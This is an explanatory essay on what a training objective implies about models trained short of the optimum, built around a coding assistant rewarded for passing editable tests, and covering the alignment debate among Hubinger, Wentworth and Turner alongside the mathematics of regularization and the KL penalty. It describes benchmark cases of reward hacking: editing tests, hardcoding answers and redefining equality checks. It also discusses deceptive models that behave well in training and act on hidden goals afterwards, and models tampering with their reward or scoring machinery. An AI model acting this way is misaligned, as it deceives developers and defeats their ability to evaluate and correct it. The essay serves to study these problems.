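# What a training objective implies about a model that was never trained to optimality

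## What does it mean to say that an objective forces a behaviour?

Developers of modern AI systems choose a numerical measure of success, called the objective, and run a procedure that adjusts the system until it scores well. People often predict how such a system will act by working out what the best-scoring system would do and assuming that the trained system will do the same. They can use this argument to raise alarm (the best-scoring system would deceive its examiners) or to reassure (the best-scoring system would be honest). In both cases the argument has a gap, because developers train the actual system for a limited time on a limited budget, so it may not be the best-scoring one.

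Suppose a company trains a coding assistant by rewarding it whenever the program it writes passes a set of tests. The tests are in the folder where the assistant works, and it can open and change them. Whether the reward implies that the assistant will edit the tests depends on which assistants the claim covers, and people who disagree about the answer have often not settled that.

### The parts of training

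A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each setting of the weights gives one rule for turning inputs into outputs, so two different settings count as two models. When the outputs are actions, such as running a command or changing a file, the rule is usually called a policy.

The objective is either a loss, which developers want small, or a reward, which they want large. Either one is an average over a stated distribution of inputs, and that distribution is as much a part of the objective as the scoring rule. Language models usually start with pretraining, where the loss measures how badly they predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and developers introduce rewards later. The coding assistant's reward is realistic. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of a family of open language models from the Allen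 Institute for AI (Ai2). For programming problems, the developers tried two rewards: the percentage of tests that a program passed, and a stricter one that gave 1 if the program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

The main training method is gradient descent, which takes a batch of examples, works out for each weight whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss on that batch, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats with the next batch. Rewards have to be handled indirectly, because a test run can't be differentiated. In Olmo 3, the model makes several attempts at the same problem. The procedure subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then shifts the weights so that above-average attempts become more probable and below-average ones less. If every attempt earned the same reward, the differences are all zero and the group is dropped from the batch.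 Suppose one attempt passes because the program works and another because the assistant rewrote the tests. Both earn 1, so the reward does not distinguish them. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats it as almost a tautology that successful cheating in training strengthens the tendency to cheat. Successful honest work strengthens the tendency to work honestly in the same way.

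The result of training depends partly on chance, through the seed, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) describes training as a routine that takes an amount of data, a model size, a seed and other settings, and returns a model. Changing only the seed produces a different model. The models differ enough that Kim and colleagues got a lower loss by averaging the predictions of several of them than from a single model of the same size.

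The inputs a model meets in use may differ from its training distribution, which is the range and frequency of the inputs it saw in training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine an agent that earns a reward for reaching a door, in mazes where every door happens to be red. During training, "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two policies would send the agent to different places.

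Factors besides the objective shape the trained model. Regularization is any addition to training that penalizes some models, such as those with large weights, in ways the original objective does not. Early stopping means ending training before the loss has stopped falling. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure favour some models over others that fit the data equally well. If most agents trained in the red-door mazes chased red things, inductive bias would be the reason.

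### Forced and permitted

The claim that an objective L forces a behaviour B has this general form:

Every model in S shows B,

where S is a set of models that somebody has picked out by reference to L. A much weaker claim is that L permits B, meaning that at least one model in S shows it. The two fit together neatly: L permits B exactly when L does not force the absence of B.

For the coding assistant, let S be, for now, the set of all assistants that earn the full reward on every training problem, and let B be editing the tests on at least one of those problems. Suppose that each problem has an honest solution and that the model is large enough to represent an assistant that finds them all. That assistant belongs to S and never edits a test, so the reward does not force editing. Another member of S rewrites every test so that it passes automatically, so the reward permits editing.

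Real agents have both solved problems honestly and tampered with the tests. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents a folder containing a problem, a test script and a file of test cases, all of them editable. On the 145 problems whose tests were sound, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5 produced a legitimate correct solution 77.2% of the time, Google's Gemini CLI 58.6% and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, 42.1%. Codex and Claude Code never modified the test files. Gemini CLI did so before testing in 0.7% of cases, which is one problem. Because the agents had already been trained by their makers, these figures don't show what training on this particular score would produce. They do show that honest work and tampering can both earn full marks on a single problem. One honest solution with full marks is enough to refute the claim that the reward forces editing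 on that problem, but even many such solutions would not show that the reward rules editing out.

The answer changes if a test is wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. In one problem, the function should return 2 for a certain input, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. No program that follows the description can pass. If the assistant's training included such a problem, every assistant with full reward would have to take some shortcut on it, so the objective would force that behaviour.

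The reward still does not force the model to edit the tests. Zhong and colleagues found models passing in other ways: writing a program that treats the tested input as a special case, redefining the equality check so that any answer counts as equal, or keeping a record of earlier calls to answer the same question differently the second time. The reward forces the model to depart from the description somehow, and editing the tests is one way to do that unless the developers lock the test files. Naturally occurring mistakes work much the same way. Nine of the *EvilGenie* problems had defective tests; one of them accepted only the pair (20250126, 1) for an input where any pair of the form (A, 1) is correct. On those nine problems, the three agents hardcoded expected answers in four, three and two cases, and none edited a test file. The scoring rule is the same throughout these examples, but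 the problems and the available actions vary, so a claim about forced behaviour has to specify them.

It also has to specify where B happens. Suppose the company locks the tests during training but its customers don't lock theirs. Then we can't infer from full reward in training alone whether an assistant will edit tests in use. Some assistants in S will edit the customers' tests and some will not, just as some of the maze agents go to the blue door and others to the red object.

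Whatever L and B are, a forced behaviour must appear in every member of S. Enlarging S can therefore remove forced behaviours but never add one, because a new member may lack B while the old members behave as before. Suppose one training problem in two hundred has a wrong test, and we relax S to include all assistants that earn at least 99% of the full reward. An assistant that solves the sound problems honestly and fails the defective ones earns 99.5%, so it now belongs to S and the shortcut is no longer forced. Enlarging S can add permitted behaviours but never remove one.

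If S is empty, "every model in S shows B" is true for any B, because S contains no counterexample. Suppose a stricter reward is given only when a program passes the tests and also follows the description, and let S be the assistants that earn it on every problem, including one with a test that contradicts the description. No assistant does, so it is true both that every assistant in S edits the tests and that every assistant in S leaves them alone. Because such statements are uninformative, a claim that an objective forces a behaviour should come with some reason to think that S has a member.

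A published rate of cheating describes how often one finished model cheats across many tasks. It is easy to confuse with the share of models in some set S that cheat, which is a different quantity. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on tasks with tempting shortcuts and measured exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%, with sharp differences by style of post-training (the stages after pretraining). In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks and 2.9% of another, and a stricter prompt reduced its rate on a third set from 92% to 1%.

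### Why training stops before the optimum

It was convenient to let S be the set of assistants that earn every possible point, but developers of large models do not normally train until no improvement is left. They have a fixed amount of computation, and at some point another training step achieves less than the same computation would achieve elsewhere.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put numbers on this. They trained language models of many sizes and fitted the loss with a simple formula. With N for the number of weights and T for the number of training steps, it reads

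loss = (N_c / N)^0.076 + (T_c / T)^0.76,

where N_c and T_c are constants. The first term is the loss that a model of that size would approach if training went on for ever. The second is the part that further training would still remove. At a fixed batch size, computation is proportional to N × T, so on a given budget a larger model gets fewer steps. Minimizing the sum while holding N × T constant makes the second term 0.076/0.76 of the first, that is, one tenth. The best use of the budget is to stop with the loss about 10% above where it would eventually settle, and to have spent the savings on a larger model. The paper's own heading for the finding is "Convergence is inefficient".

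Later work moved the stopping point. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a 2022 study built around a model called Chinchilla found that most large models of the day had been trained on far too little text. GPT-3 had trained on about 1.7 tokens (pieces of text) for each weight, and the study recommended about 20. Kaplan and colleagues had extrapolated from the early part of many runs, which biased them towards large models and short training. Developers now often go far beyond 20 to get a small model that is cheap to run; Kim and colleagues mention ratios of 2,000. Because going past 20 tokens per weight can lower a small model's loss further, a run that stops at 20 still stops while the loss is falling. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (2026) describes a similar rule in methods that take computation into account when selecting training data,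 which is to stop when the gain from another unit of computation drops below a threshold that depends on the budget.

A shortage of data is a separate reason to stop training. When developers repeat the same text too many times, the model starts to fit quirks specific to that text, and its loss on new text rises. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in experiments on 100 million tokens, the best number of passes over the data fell from 21 for the smallest models to 6 for the largest.

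Olmo 3 is a recent and unusually well-documented case. The team planned to pretrain its 32-billion-weight model on about 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped at 5.5 trillion. The final stage, training on rewards, took about five days, and Ai2 released the model in November 2025. The developers then continued the same reward run for another 21 days on 224 processors to produce the December model. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* announcement, the longer run added more than 5 points on AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and more than 20 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. Benchmark scores may not track training rewards, but these gains make it hard to maintain that the November model was the best its objective allowed. The developers also chose when to stop training the December model.

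### Which models should count

An argument about optimal models therefore needs a further step to apply to the assistant a company releases. There are four main options for which models the argument should cover.

- S can be the exactly optimal set, all models that reach the best possible value of the objective; when B is acceptable conduct, the alignment literature calls the resulting claim outer alignment at optimum.
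- S can be the near-optimal set, all models whose score lies within some tolerance ε of the best value.
- S can be the reachable set, all models that a stated training procedure can output, given its permitted initializations, data orders, settings and stopping times.
- One can also weight the models by the output distribution of training, the probability that the procedure, run with random seeds, ends at each of them, and ask whether a model drawn from that distribution would probably show B.

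Every exactly optimal model is also near-optimal, whatever the tolerance, so any behaviour shared by all near-optimal models is shared by all exactly optimal ones. The reachable set need not contain either of these sets or lie inside either of them. A training procedure may miss every optimal model, and if it can stop very early, it can output models that are far from optimal.

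## Why not ask only what exactly optimal models do?

The set of exactly optimal models is the easiest to reason about, because you only have to study the objective, not learning rates, architectures or stopping times. Alignment researchers often judge objectives this way, usually with a definition from Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper with the red-door mazes.

That paper had split the alignment problem in two. Outer alignment meant fitting the loss function to the goal its designers had in mind. Inner alignment meant fitting the goal of the trained model, where the model has one, to the loss function. Hubinger soon judged the outer half too vague. If the designers care about a quantity V, must the loss be an exact rescaling of −V? Hubinger thought that nearly impossible to achieve, and in early 2020 proposed a weaker condition, "outer aligned at optimum". For a class of models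 𝓜 and a loss L, let

ℓ* = the minimum of L(M) over all M in 𝓜.

The loss is outer aligned at optimum if every M in 𝓜 with L(M) = ℓ* is at least trying to do what we want. So S is the exactly optimal set and B is "trying to do what we want". The word "trying" allows honest mistakes. For example, a perfect imitation of a person makes the same errors as the person. Hubinger let 𝓜 contain all functions from inputs to outputs, but conceded that this class is obviously too large.

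Under a November 2020 revision, an objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. To check whether a model is intent aligned, one infers its apparent goal from its behaviour, imagines a policy that pursues the same goal without mistakes, and asks whether that policy would do anything people judge bad or dangerous. A footnote explains that in this limit the model has optimal loss on every input it ever meets, in use as well as in training. The coding assistant therefore no longer counts as optimal if it earns full marks on the company's locked training problems and then edits its customers' tests, provided the objective also penalizes those edits.

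### What the definition gains

The definition separates the objective from the optimizer, for which Hubinger gave two reasons. The first is that a fact about the optimum of a loss stays true when the architecture changes. Similarly, the plan "train image classifiers" has benefited from every advance in machine learning, while the plan "train a plain convolutional network" soon fell behind newer designs. The second is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal when it is optimized hard. A loss that gives good results at today's level of skill may give bad ones when a stronger optimizer drives it lower. If every optimum is good, a model that reaches an optimum will meet the goal. Hubinger granted that a model can still fail to meet it before reaching an optimum, for instance because it settles on a proxy or deceives its trainers.

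Hubinger used the definition to compare training proposals. In one, developers train a model to imitate a human who can consult the model. The optimum is known to be a large tree of humans consulting humans, and people can at least argue about how such a tree would behave. In another proposal, debate, two models argue in front of a human judge. Nobody knows how optimal models would argue, and false claims might be easier to defend than true ones. The method is therefore informative only where someone can work out what the optimum is.

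### Objections to the definition

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pointed out that a model could satisfy the standard by memorizing. Any model receives finitely many inputs, so a lookup table with the right answer to each has perfect loss. Ngo suggested counting every input the model could ever receive. Hubinger kept to the inputs it actually receives, because "could" introduces a counterfactual that is hard to define. Another participant replied that the problem remained, because if a lookup table is never intent aligned and one is always among the optimal models, no objective can be outer aligned.

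The table is less of a problem for claims about behavior, because it answers every input on the list correctly and so never misbehaves there. It does undermine claims about motives and about inputs outside the list, where a table can contain anything.

Ngo also asked what optimal behaviour means in a world that keeps changing. The usual mathematical setting is a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Hubinger replied that a richer description of the state can include the changes, but acknowledged that the original reward may not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to break down as a concept when it isn't. The coding assistant's reward, for example, is defined for a folder containing a problem and a test script, but not for sending an email or deleting a database.

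Even when the loss for each prediction is fixed, "optimal" can be ambiguous. Suppose people read a language model's predictions and act on them. "Optimal" could mean giving the best answer to each question as it arrives, in which case the model just predicts. It could also mean having the lowest total loss over the model's whole history, and then the model may do better by giving answers that lead people to ask it easier questions or that make the world more predictable.

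Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of learning agents, found the terms confusing and thought their definitions needed mathematical notation and at least one very simple toy model. Intent alignment depends on recovering a goal perfectly from behaviour, and it is far from clear what perfect recovery would be. Kosoy's test case was a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system. The researcher has good goals and apparently adequate skills, yet the outcome is a catastrophe, which Hubinger's scheme is supposed to rule out. This complaint is fair, but it is mostly about the word "aligned". If we replace that word with a concrete behaviour, such as editing test files, and specify the loss, the inputs and the class of models, then "every optimal model does this" is an exact mathematical statement.

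A harsher comment was that no loss function would pass. For any optimal model M, there is a model M′ that is identical except that it hacks the operating system before it answers. M′ gives the same output as M on every input, so it has the same loss, but it is plainly not aligned. Hubinger's answer was to count every channel through which the model affects the world as part of its output. That makes M and M′ different functions, but it helps only if the objective scores the extra channels. M′ is still optimal under a loss that scores only the answer. Most losses in use are of this kind, so the comment, read strictly, is right about them.

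Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarizing alignment research, had a different reservation about Hubinger's scheme, which separates failures in use where the model has lost its competence from those where it competently pursues the wrong thing. Shah expected performance to rise smoothly with more computation, data and model capacity, with no clear divide between the two kinds of failure, so he preferred not to separate them. If he is right, the optimum is just the far end of a curve, and people who want to know about real models should study the rest of it. But a model's behaviour may still change abruptly while its average loss changes smoothly, because a behaviour that matters on one input in a million can appear or vanish with little effect on the average.

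### Wentworth's reading

John Wentworth, in *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), took the optimum in another sense. The optimal policy is

π* = the policy that maximizes E[total reward],

where the expectation runs over the training distribution. Suppose training produces a harmful policy. If that policy is optimal, the objective has rated a harmful policy as highly as any other, and outer alignment has failed. If the policy isn't optimal, the optimizer has failed to do its job. There is no third case, so with perfect optimization every failure in use is an outer failure, whether or not the model contains anything like a goal.

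Wentworth illustrated the argument with evolution, treating reproductive success among our ancestors as the objective. Wanting birth control did not reduce their reproductive success, because they had no birth control. The desire became a problem when the environment changed, so the fault lies with the objective. Masturbation was always available and presumably wasted some effort, so a better optimizer would have removed it.

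In a discussion under Abram Demski's *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Wentworth went further and argued that the objective, data and prior (what a learner assumes before it sees data) form one unit. Swapping "true" and "false" in an image classifier's loss function produces the same classifier as swapping the labels in its data set, so if the bad loss is an outer failure, the bad data must be one too.

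Ngo objected that this leaves almost nothing to count as a failure of inner alignment. No training environment matches the world exactly, so nearly every fault that appears in deployment would be attributed to the objective, even though the term "inner alignment" was coined for such faults of generalization. Hubinger replied that outer alignment should concern only the objective function. "Infinite data" is meant to remove generalization from the question, so it covers deployment as well as training.

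Wentworth replied that unlimited data doesn't settle which distribution the data come from. Hubinger thought that this didn't matter for supervised learning, because perfect loss requires the right answer on every input, however rare. His reply works if the correct answer to a given input, or the odds of each answer, stay the same everywhere and the model can fit each input separately. Then only the frequencies of the inputs differ, and they don't affect the optimum. The reply fails when the odds change. For example, a medical scan may not contain enough information to settle whether the patient has cancer, so with unlimited data the same image appears with different labels. If 60% of patients with that image have cancer in the training hospitals and 30% do where doctors later use the system, the best prediction under the usual logarithmic loss is 0.6 for the first population, 0.3 for the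 second and 0.45 for an equal mixture.

Demski traced the disagreement to two notions of optimization. Wentworth has in mind problems where one has everything needed to score a candidate. In the problems Hubinger has in mind, some of that information is missing, because developers want good performance on inputs they have not seen and the training loss is only a proxy for it. Demski added that developers sometimes prefer a model with a worse training loss because of how they obtained it, and gave early stopping as the clearest example. Those developers are not aiming for the exact optimum of the training loss.

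Most of the disagreement between Wentworth and Hubinger goes away once the objective includes its distribution of inputs. Wentworth is asking about models that are optimal on the training distribution, and Hubinger about models that are optimal on every input they will ever receive. The same behaviour can be required for optimality in one sense and only allowed in the other.

Wentworth and Hubinger reach opposite conclusions about deception. Suppose a model has a goal of its own, behaves perfectly throughout training so that its developers will release it, and acts on the goal afterwards. Its training loss equals that of an honest model, so it belongs to Wentworth's optimal set, and the objective permits it. Wentworth therefore concludes that under perfect optimization deception is always an outer failure. Hubinger concludes that it never is, because a deceptive model must eventually misbehave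 on some input, and the loss on that input disqualifies it. Hubinger's conclusion holds only if the objective penalizes the misbehaviour when it occurs. If the model can seize the scoring machinery and give itself a perfect score, it may stay optimal, and Hubinger would then call it an outer failure too, because he counts the ways of hacking a loss as part of its specification.

Neither conclusion gives developers much protection. They can't train on future inputs, so they can't select directly for Hubinger's optimal set, and Wentworth's optimal set may contain the deceptive model.

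### Forced at the optimum and nowhere else

Including the input on which a deceptive model misbehaves doesn't help much if that input is rare. Wentworth made this point about inputs that are rare in training and common in use, and a stronger version can hold when there are infinitely many inputs. Suppose the inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and input k occurs with probability 1/2^k. A model's loss is 1 on each input where it misbehaves and 0 on the rest. Every exactly optimal model has expected loss 0, so it behaves well on every input. But a model that misbehaves only on input 20 has expected loss 1/2^20, about one in a million, and a model that misbehaves only on input 40 has expected loss of about one in a trillion. However small a positive tolerance we choose, some model within it misbehaves, so the violation gap is zero.

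There are finitely many real inputs, so the gap is positive in principle. But a specific prompt of a few hundred words is far too improbable for any training run or test to detect, so a model that misbehaves only on that prompt is optimal for every practical purpose. A behaviour that only exactly optimal models must show is a poor guide to models that training leaves some distance from the optimum. A later worked example compares such a case with the other definitions.

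### When no optimal model exists

The optimal set can also be empty, and for one of the most common losses in machine learning it often is. Take a classifier that computes a score s for each example and has to say yes or no. Let y be +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The cross-entropy loss on that example is

log(1 + e^(−ys)),

which is small when the score is large and has the right sign. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights gives every example a score with the right sign. If the score is proportional to the weights, doubling them all doubles every score and lowers every loss. With ys = 1 the loss is 0.31, with ys = 5 it is 0.0067, and with ys = 10 it is 0.000045. It can get as close to zero as one likes, but at finite weights it never arrives. No setting of the weights is best, because doubling any good one gives a better one.

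Language models have the same feature because they turn scores into probabilities with the softmax, a function that never gives exactly 0 or 1 for finite scores. If some passage in the training text always continues with the same word, the ideal prediction is certainty, which the model can only approach. If the coding assistant picks its next piece of text at random from such probabilities, it always has some chance of writing a program that fails, so its average reward stays below the maximum. No assistant would then earn full reward on every problem, and any claim about all assistants that do would be true but worthless. This problem goes away if the assistant always takes its most probable next step. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so strictly speaking some largest usable weight exists, and with it perhaps a best model, but a safety claim should not depend on the number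 format.

One repair is to use Hubinger's class of all functions, which includes functions that predict with complete certainty. The optimal set then has members, but none of them is a network with finite weights. Asking about the limit instead may not give a single answer, because models may approach different limits as their loss falls. In the mazes where every door is red, suppose an object's score is the sum of a if it is a door and b if it is red. The target always scores a + b in training. The settings (a, b) = (10, 0) and (0, 10) have exactly the same loss, and one can scale up either of them forever. Given a blue door, the first gives a score of 10 and the second a score of 0. Both sequences of models approach the best possible loss, but they disagree about blue doors at every scale.

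### Turner's objection

These difficulties concern which models are optimal, but Alex Turner objects to reasoning from the optimum at all. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he compares a loss function to a chisel, which shapes a statue but needn't look like it. In the training methods Turner has in mind, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but the model need not come to pursue reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded for putting away trash, the updates strengthen whatever it was computing as it did so, which may be a habit of recognizing and grabbing trash with no thought of reward.

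Turner thinks it is a mistake to look for an objective that would be safe for a very capable agent to maximize. An agent that cares about how highly some judge rates its plans for making diamonds will look for plans that fool the judge, so Turner would rather have an agent that cares about diamonds themselves. Turner cites in support Ngo's earlier advice to worry less about what happens at an objective's extremes.

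Cheating on tests has spread, but Turner's follow-up, *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, argues that most of what people call reward hacking consists of finding unintended solutions, such as hardcoding the expected outputs, rather than pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a Claude model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is decent evidence against a strong drive to tamper, but it reveals little about milder forms because, as Turner admits, nobody can reliably tell why a model chose a given action.

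Since 2022, Turner has also come to think reward-seeking is more likely, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously. The original argument assumed that a system early in training has no concept of reward, so updates could not strengthen thoughts about it. Language models, however, are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. One commenter on the follow-up argued that models such as OpenAI's o3 already want to "solve the task" in a sense that includes tampering with the testing code, which is closer to seeking reward than to doing what people intended.

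Turner's objection is a good one against inferring that a model which scores well must want to score well, or that a trained model will do something because the best model does. It doesn't refute the claim that every optimal model shows B, which is not about what a model wants or what training produces. For example, a policy that edits every test file out of habit earns the same reward as one that schemes to do it.

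Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, defended using the optimum as evidence about what training will produce. He argued that if model A has a lower loss than model B, that is a strong first reason to expect gradient descent to find A, even though it won't find the exact optimum. Further training tends to correct a behaviour that raises the loss, unless the optimizer gets stuck or the behaviour does damage first. Turner answered that an agent learns only from what it tries, so no update will favour a highly rewarded act that the agent never attempts.

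Both of them can be right about the same run. Suppose that on some problem the coding assistant works honestly 40% of the time, edits the tests 1% of the time and fails outright the other 59%. Editing always earns 1, honest work earns 0.95 on average because of occasional slips, and failure earns 0. The optimum is to edit every time. Give each option its own score, turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, and train by plain gradient ascent on the average reward. Each score then changes at a rate equal to

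the option's probability × (its reward − the average reward).

The average reward at the start is 0.39, so the score for honest work rises at a rate of 0.40 × 0.56 = 0.224 and the score for editing at 0.01 × 0.61 = 0.006. Training therefore raises the odds of honest work over editing at first, moving the model away from the optimum, because honest work is more common and earns more than the average reward. This reverses only when outright failures have become about a tenth as common as edits. From then on training slowly favours editing, and if it continued for ever, the assistant would only edit. If a company stops training before this reversal, the assistant it releases has better odds of working honestly instead of editing than when training began, even though the objective's optimum is to edit every time.

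## Do regularization and early stopping change the objective?

If the company stops training its coding assistant before that reversal, the assistant is not optimal for its reward, but it might still be exactly optimal for a different objective. Developers penalize large weights, end runs early and hold a fine-tuned model close to the version they started from. If each of these is equivalent to adding a term to the objective, we can still apply the argument from optimality, but to the effective objective, which is the stated objective plus whatever else the training procedure in effect penalizes.

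Any finished model is optimal for some objective, such as minimizing distance from that model. So the proposal that a model is optimal for an effective objective has content only if someone can write that objective down before seeing the result.

### A penalty on the weights

Ridge regression is the simplest case. Put the inputs of n examples in a matrix X and the correct answers in a list y, and let a linear model with weights w predict Xw. Ordinary least squares minimizes the average squared error. Ridge adds λ times the sum of the squared weights:

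(1/n)‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖².

With more weights than examples, the unpenalized objective usually has infinitely many optima. The penalized objective has only one for any λ above zero. If two different settings of w tied for the lowest total, the setting halfway between them would have a squared error no higher than the average of theirs and a strictly lower sum of squared weights than the average of theirs, so its total would be lower than either of theirs. For example, if the data fix only the sum of two weights, ridge splits that sum equally between them.

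The penalty also gives the classifier on separable data an optimum, which it lacked before. Doubling the weights still lowers the loss, but it quadruples the penalty, and at some finite size the added penalty exceeds the remaining loss.

The guarantee is weaker for neural networks because the halfway argument fails. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs or the penalty. That tie is harmless because both networks behave the same way, but nothing in general rules out ties between networks that behave differently.

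Developers also choose λ, the strength of the regularization. They usually train language models with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and Kim and colleagues trace the customary strength of 0.1 to a 2020 recipe. For their larger models, trained on 200 million tokens, the best value was 3.2, about 30 times as much. The stated loss is the same at both values, so a behaviour that appears at only one of them is hard to call a consequence of the loss.

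### Stopping early

Early stopping adds no term to any formula, so its effective objective has to be worked out. The mathematics is easiest for gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. On a squared-error loss one can choose coordinates in which the directions do not interact. Along a direction with curvature s, the loss is ½s(w − w*)², where w* is the best value, and gradient flow moves w at the rate s(w* − w). Starting from zero, at time t it has reached

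w(t) = (1 − e^(−st)) w*.

Steep directions, where s is large, get to their best value quickly. Shallow directions lag far behind, and a run that stops early leaves them mostly unfitted. Ridge has a similar effect, since its solution along the same direction is s/(s + λ) times w*. The two formulas give similar numbers when λ = 1/t. For t = 10 and λ = 0.1:

| Curvature s | Share of w* fitted when training stops at t = 10 | Share fitted by ridge with λ = 0.1 | Penalty that would reproduce the stopped run exactly |
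|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.995% | 90.9% | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 50.0% | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 0.095 |

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, proved that at every stopping time t, the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge with λ = 1/t. Risk here is the expected squared distance between the fitted weights and the true weights behind the data. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 weights, the ratio of the two risks never went above 1.22, and it stayed within about half a per cent of 1 when they compared solutions with equally large weights.

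The stopped run is close to the ridge solution but never identical to it, because no single λ matches every direction. But it is the exact, unique optimum of a different penalized problem. Ali and colleagues show that the penalty on a direction with curvature s is s/(e^(st) − 1), which gives the last column of the table. This penalty is nearly 1/t on shallow directions and almost zero on steep ones. So here we can write down the effective objective in advance, but no developer chose its penalty, which depends on the curvatures and therefore on the training inputs.

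All of this holds for linear models with squared error that start from zero. The exact result also has a version for finite steps, if they are small enough, and *The Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Flow for Least Squares* (Ali, Dobriban and Tibshirani, 2020) extends the comparison with ridge to training on random batches. For deep networks it is only an analogy. One reason for caution is that in certain simple deep linear networks, when training stops at a fixed accuracy, such as a loss of 10^−10, the scale of the initial weights determines which measure of size training in effect penalizes (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, a survey). Vardi also describes the bias of networks with shortcut connections between layers, such as ResNets, as not well understood, and today's language models have such connections too.

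Even for linear models, the 1.69 bound covers only average error, and two models with similar risk can act differently on a given input. In the steepest direction in the table, the stopped run fits nearly everything while ridge fits only 90%, so a behaviour that appears only above 95% would show up in the stopped model but not in the ridge model.

### A penalty for leaving a reference model

Developers who fine-tune a language model with rewards often penalize it for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model they started from. One motive, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), is to keep the model near the kind of text on which a learned reward is reliable. For a prompt x, the penalized objective is

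J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where y is a response drawn from the policy π, r is the reward and β > 0 is the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise.

This objective has an explicit optimum. Define a policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

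where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r = β log Z + β log(π*/π_ref). Substituting that into J makes the reference model cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and the objective for any other policy is lower by exactly β KL(π‖π*). Dymetman (2026) gives this proof in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, and *EXACT* (2026) derives the same optimum with Lagrange multipliers.

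Suppose that one response to a prompt earns 1 and all others earn 0, and that the reference model gives the rewarded response a probability of one in a million. At the optimum its probability is

10^−6·e^(1/β) / (10^−6·e^(1/β) + 1 − 10^−6).

At β = 0.1, e^(1/β) is about 22,000 and the optimal policy gives the response 2.2% of the time. At β = 0.05, e^(1/β) is about 485 million and the policy gives the response 99.8% of the time. The probability is 50% at β ≈ 0.072. Halving the penalty coefficient therefore makes a rare response nearly certain, with the reward unchanged.

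Because exp(r/β) is never zero, the optimal policy gives some probability to every response the reference model might give, however low its reward. An objective of this form can therefore make such a response rare but can't rule it out. Suppose 1% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are harmful and get a reward of 0, and the rest get 1. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still gives a harmful response about once in 2.2 million attempts.

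The formula also determines how the coding assistant's passing responses divide between honest work and edited tests. If a pass earns 1 either way, both get the same factor e^(1/β), so the odds between them stay what they were in the reference model. Dymetman shows that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches one of the many policies that earn the full reward, the reference model restricted to passing responses. The reward alone permits editing, but adding the penalty fixes how often passing responses involve it, and that rate comes entirely from the reference model.

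### What the prediction now depends on

The proposal's definite answers are therefore claims about the reward, the reference model and β together. Hubinger valued claims about the optimum of a loss partly because they still hold when the architecture changes, but a claim about π* does not carry over to a different reference model, and one can't check it by studying the reward alone. It is still useful, because developers have the reference model and can measure how often it behaves in a given way.

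The value of β means little without the reference model's success rate. By Dymetman's formulas, an optimum that passes 90% of the time requires a β of about 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, and about twice that if it passes half the time. A run normally uses one β for thousands of prompts on which the reference model's success rates differ widely. At β = 0.1, a success rate of one in a million rises to 2% at the optimum, and a rate of one in a thousand rises to 96%.

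Long responses make the optimal policy extremely dependent on the reference model. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that setting β to 0.001 multiplies the odds of a rewarded response by e^1000, or about 10^434. But if only one response of 1,000 tokens earns the reward, and the reference model gives each of its tokens a probability of 10%, this raises the response's probability from 10^−1000 to only about 10^−566. An exactly optimal policy may therefore almost never give the only response that earns anything. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (Ni, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that 1/β has to grow in proportion to the length of the response to make much difference.

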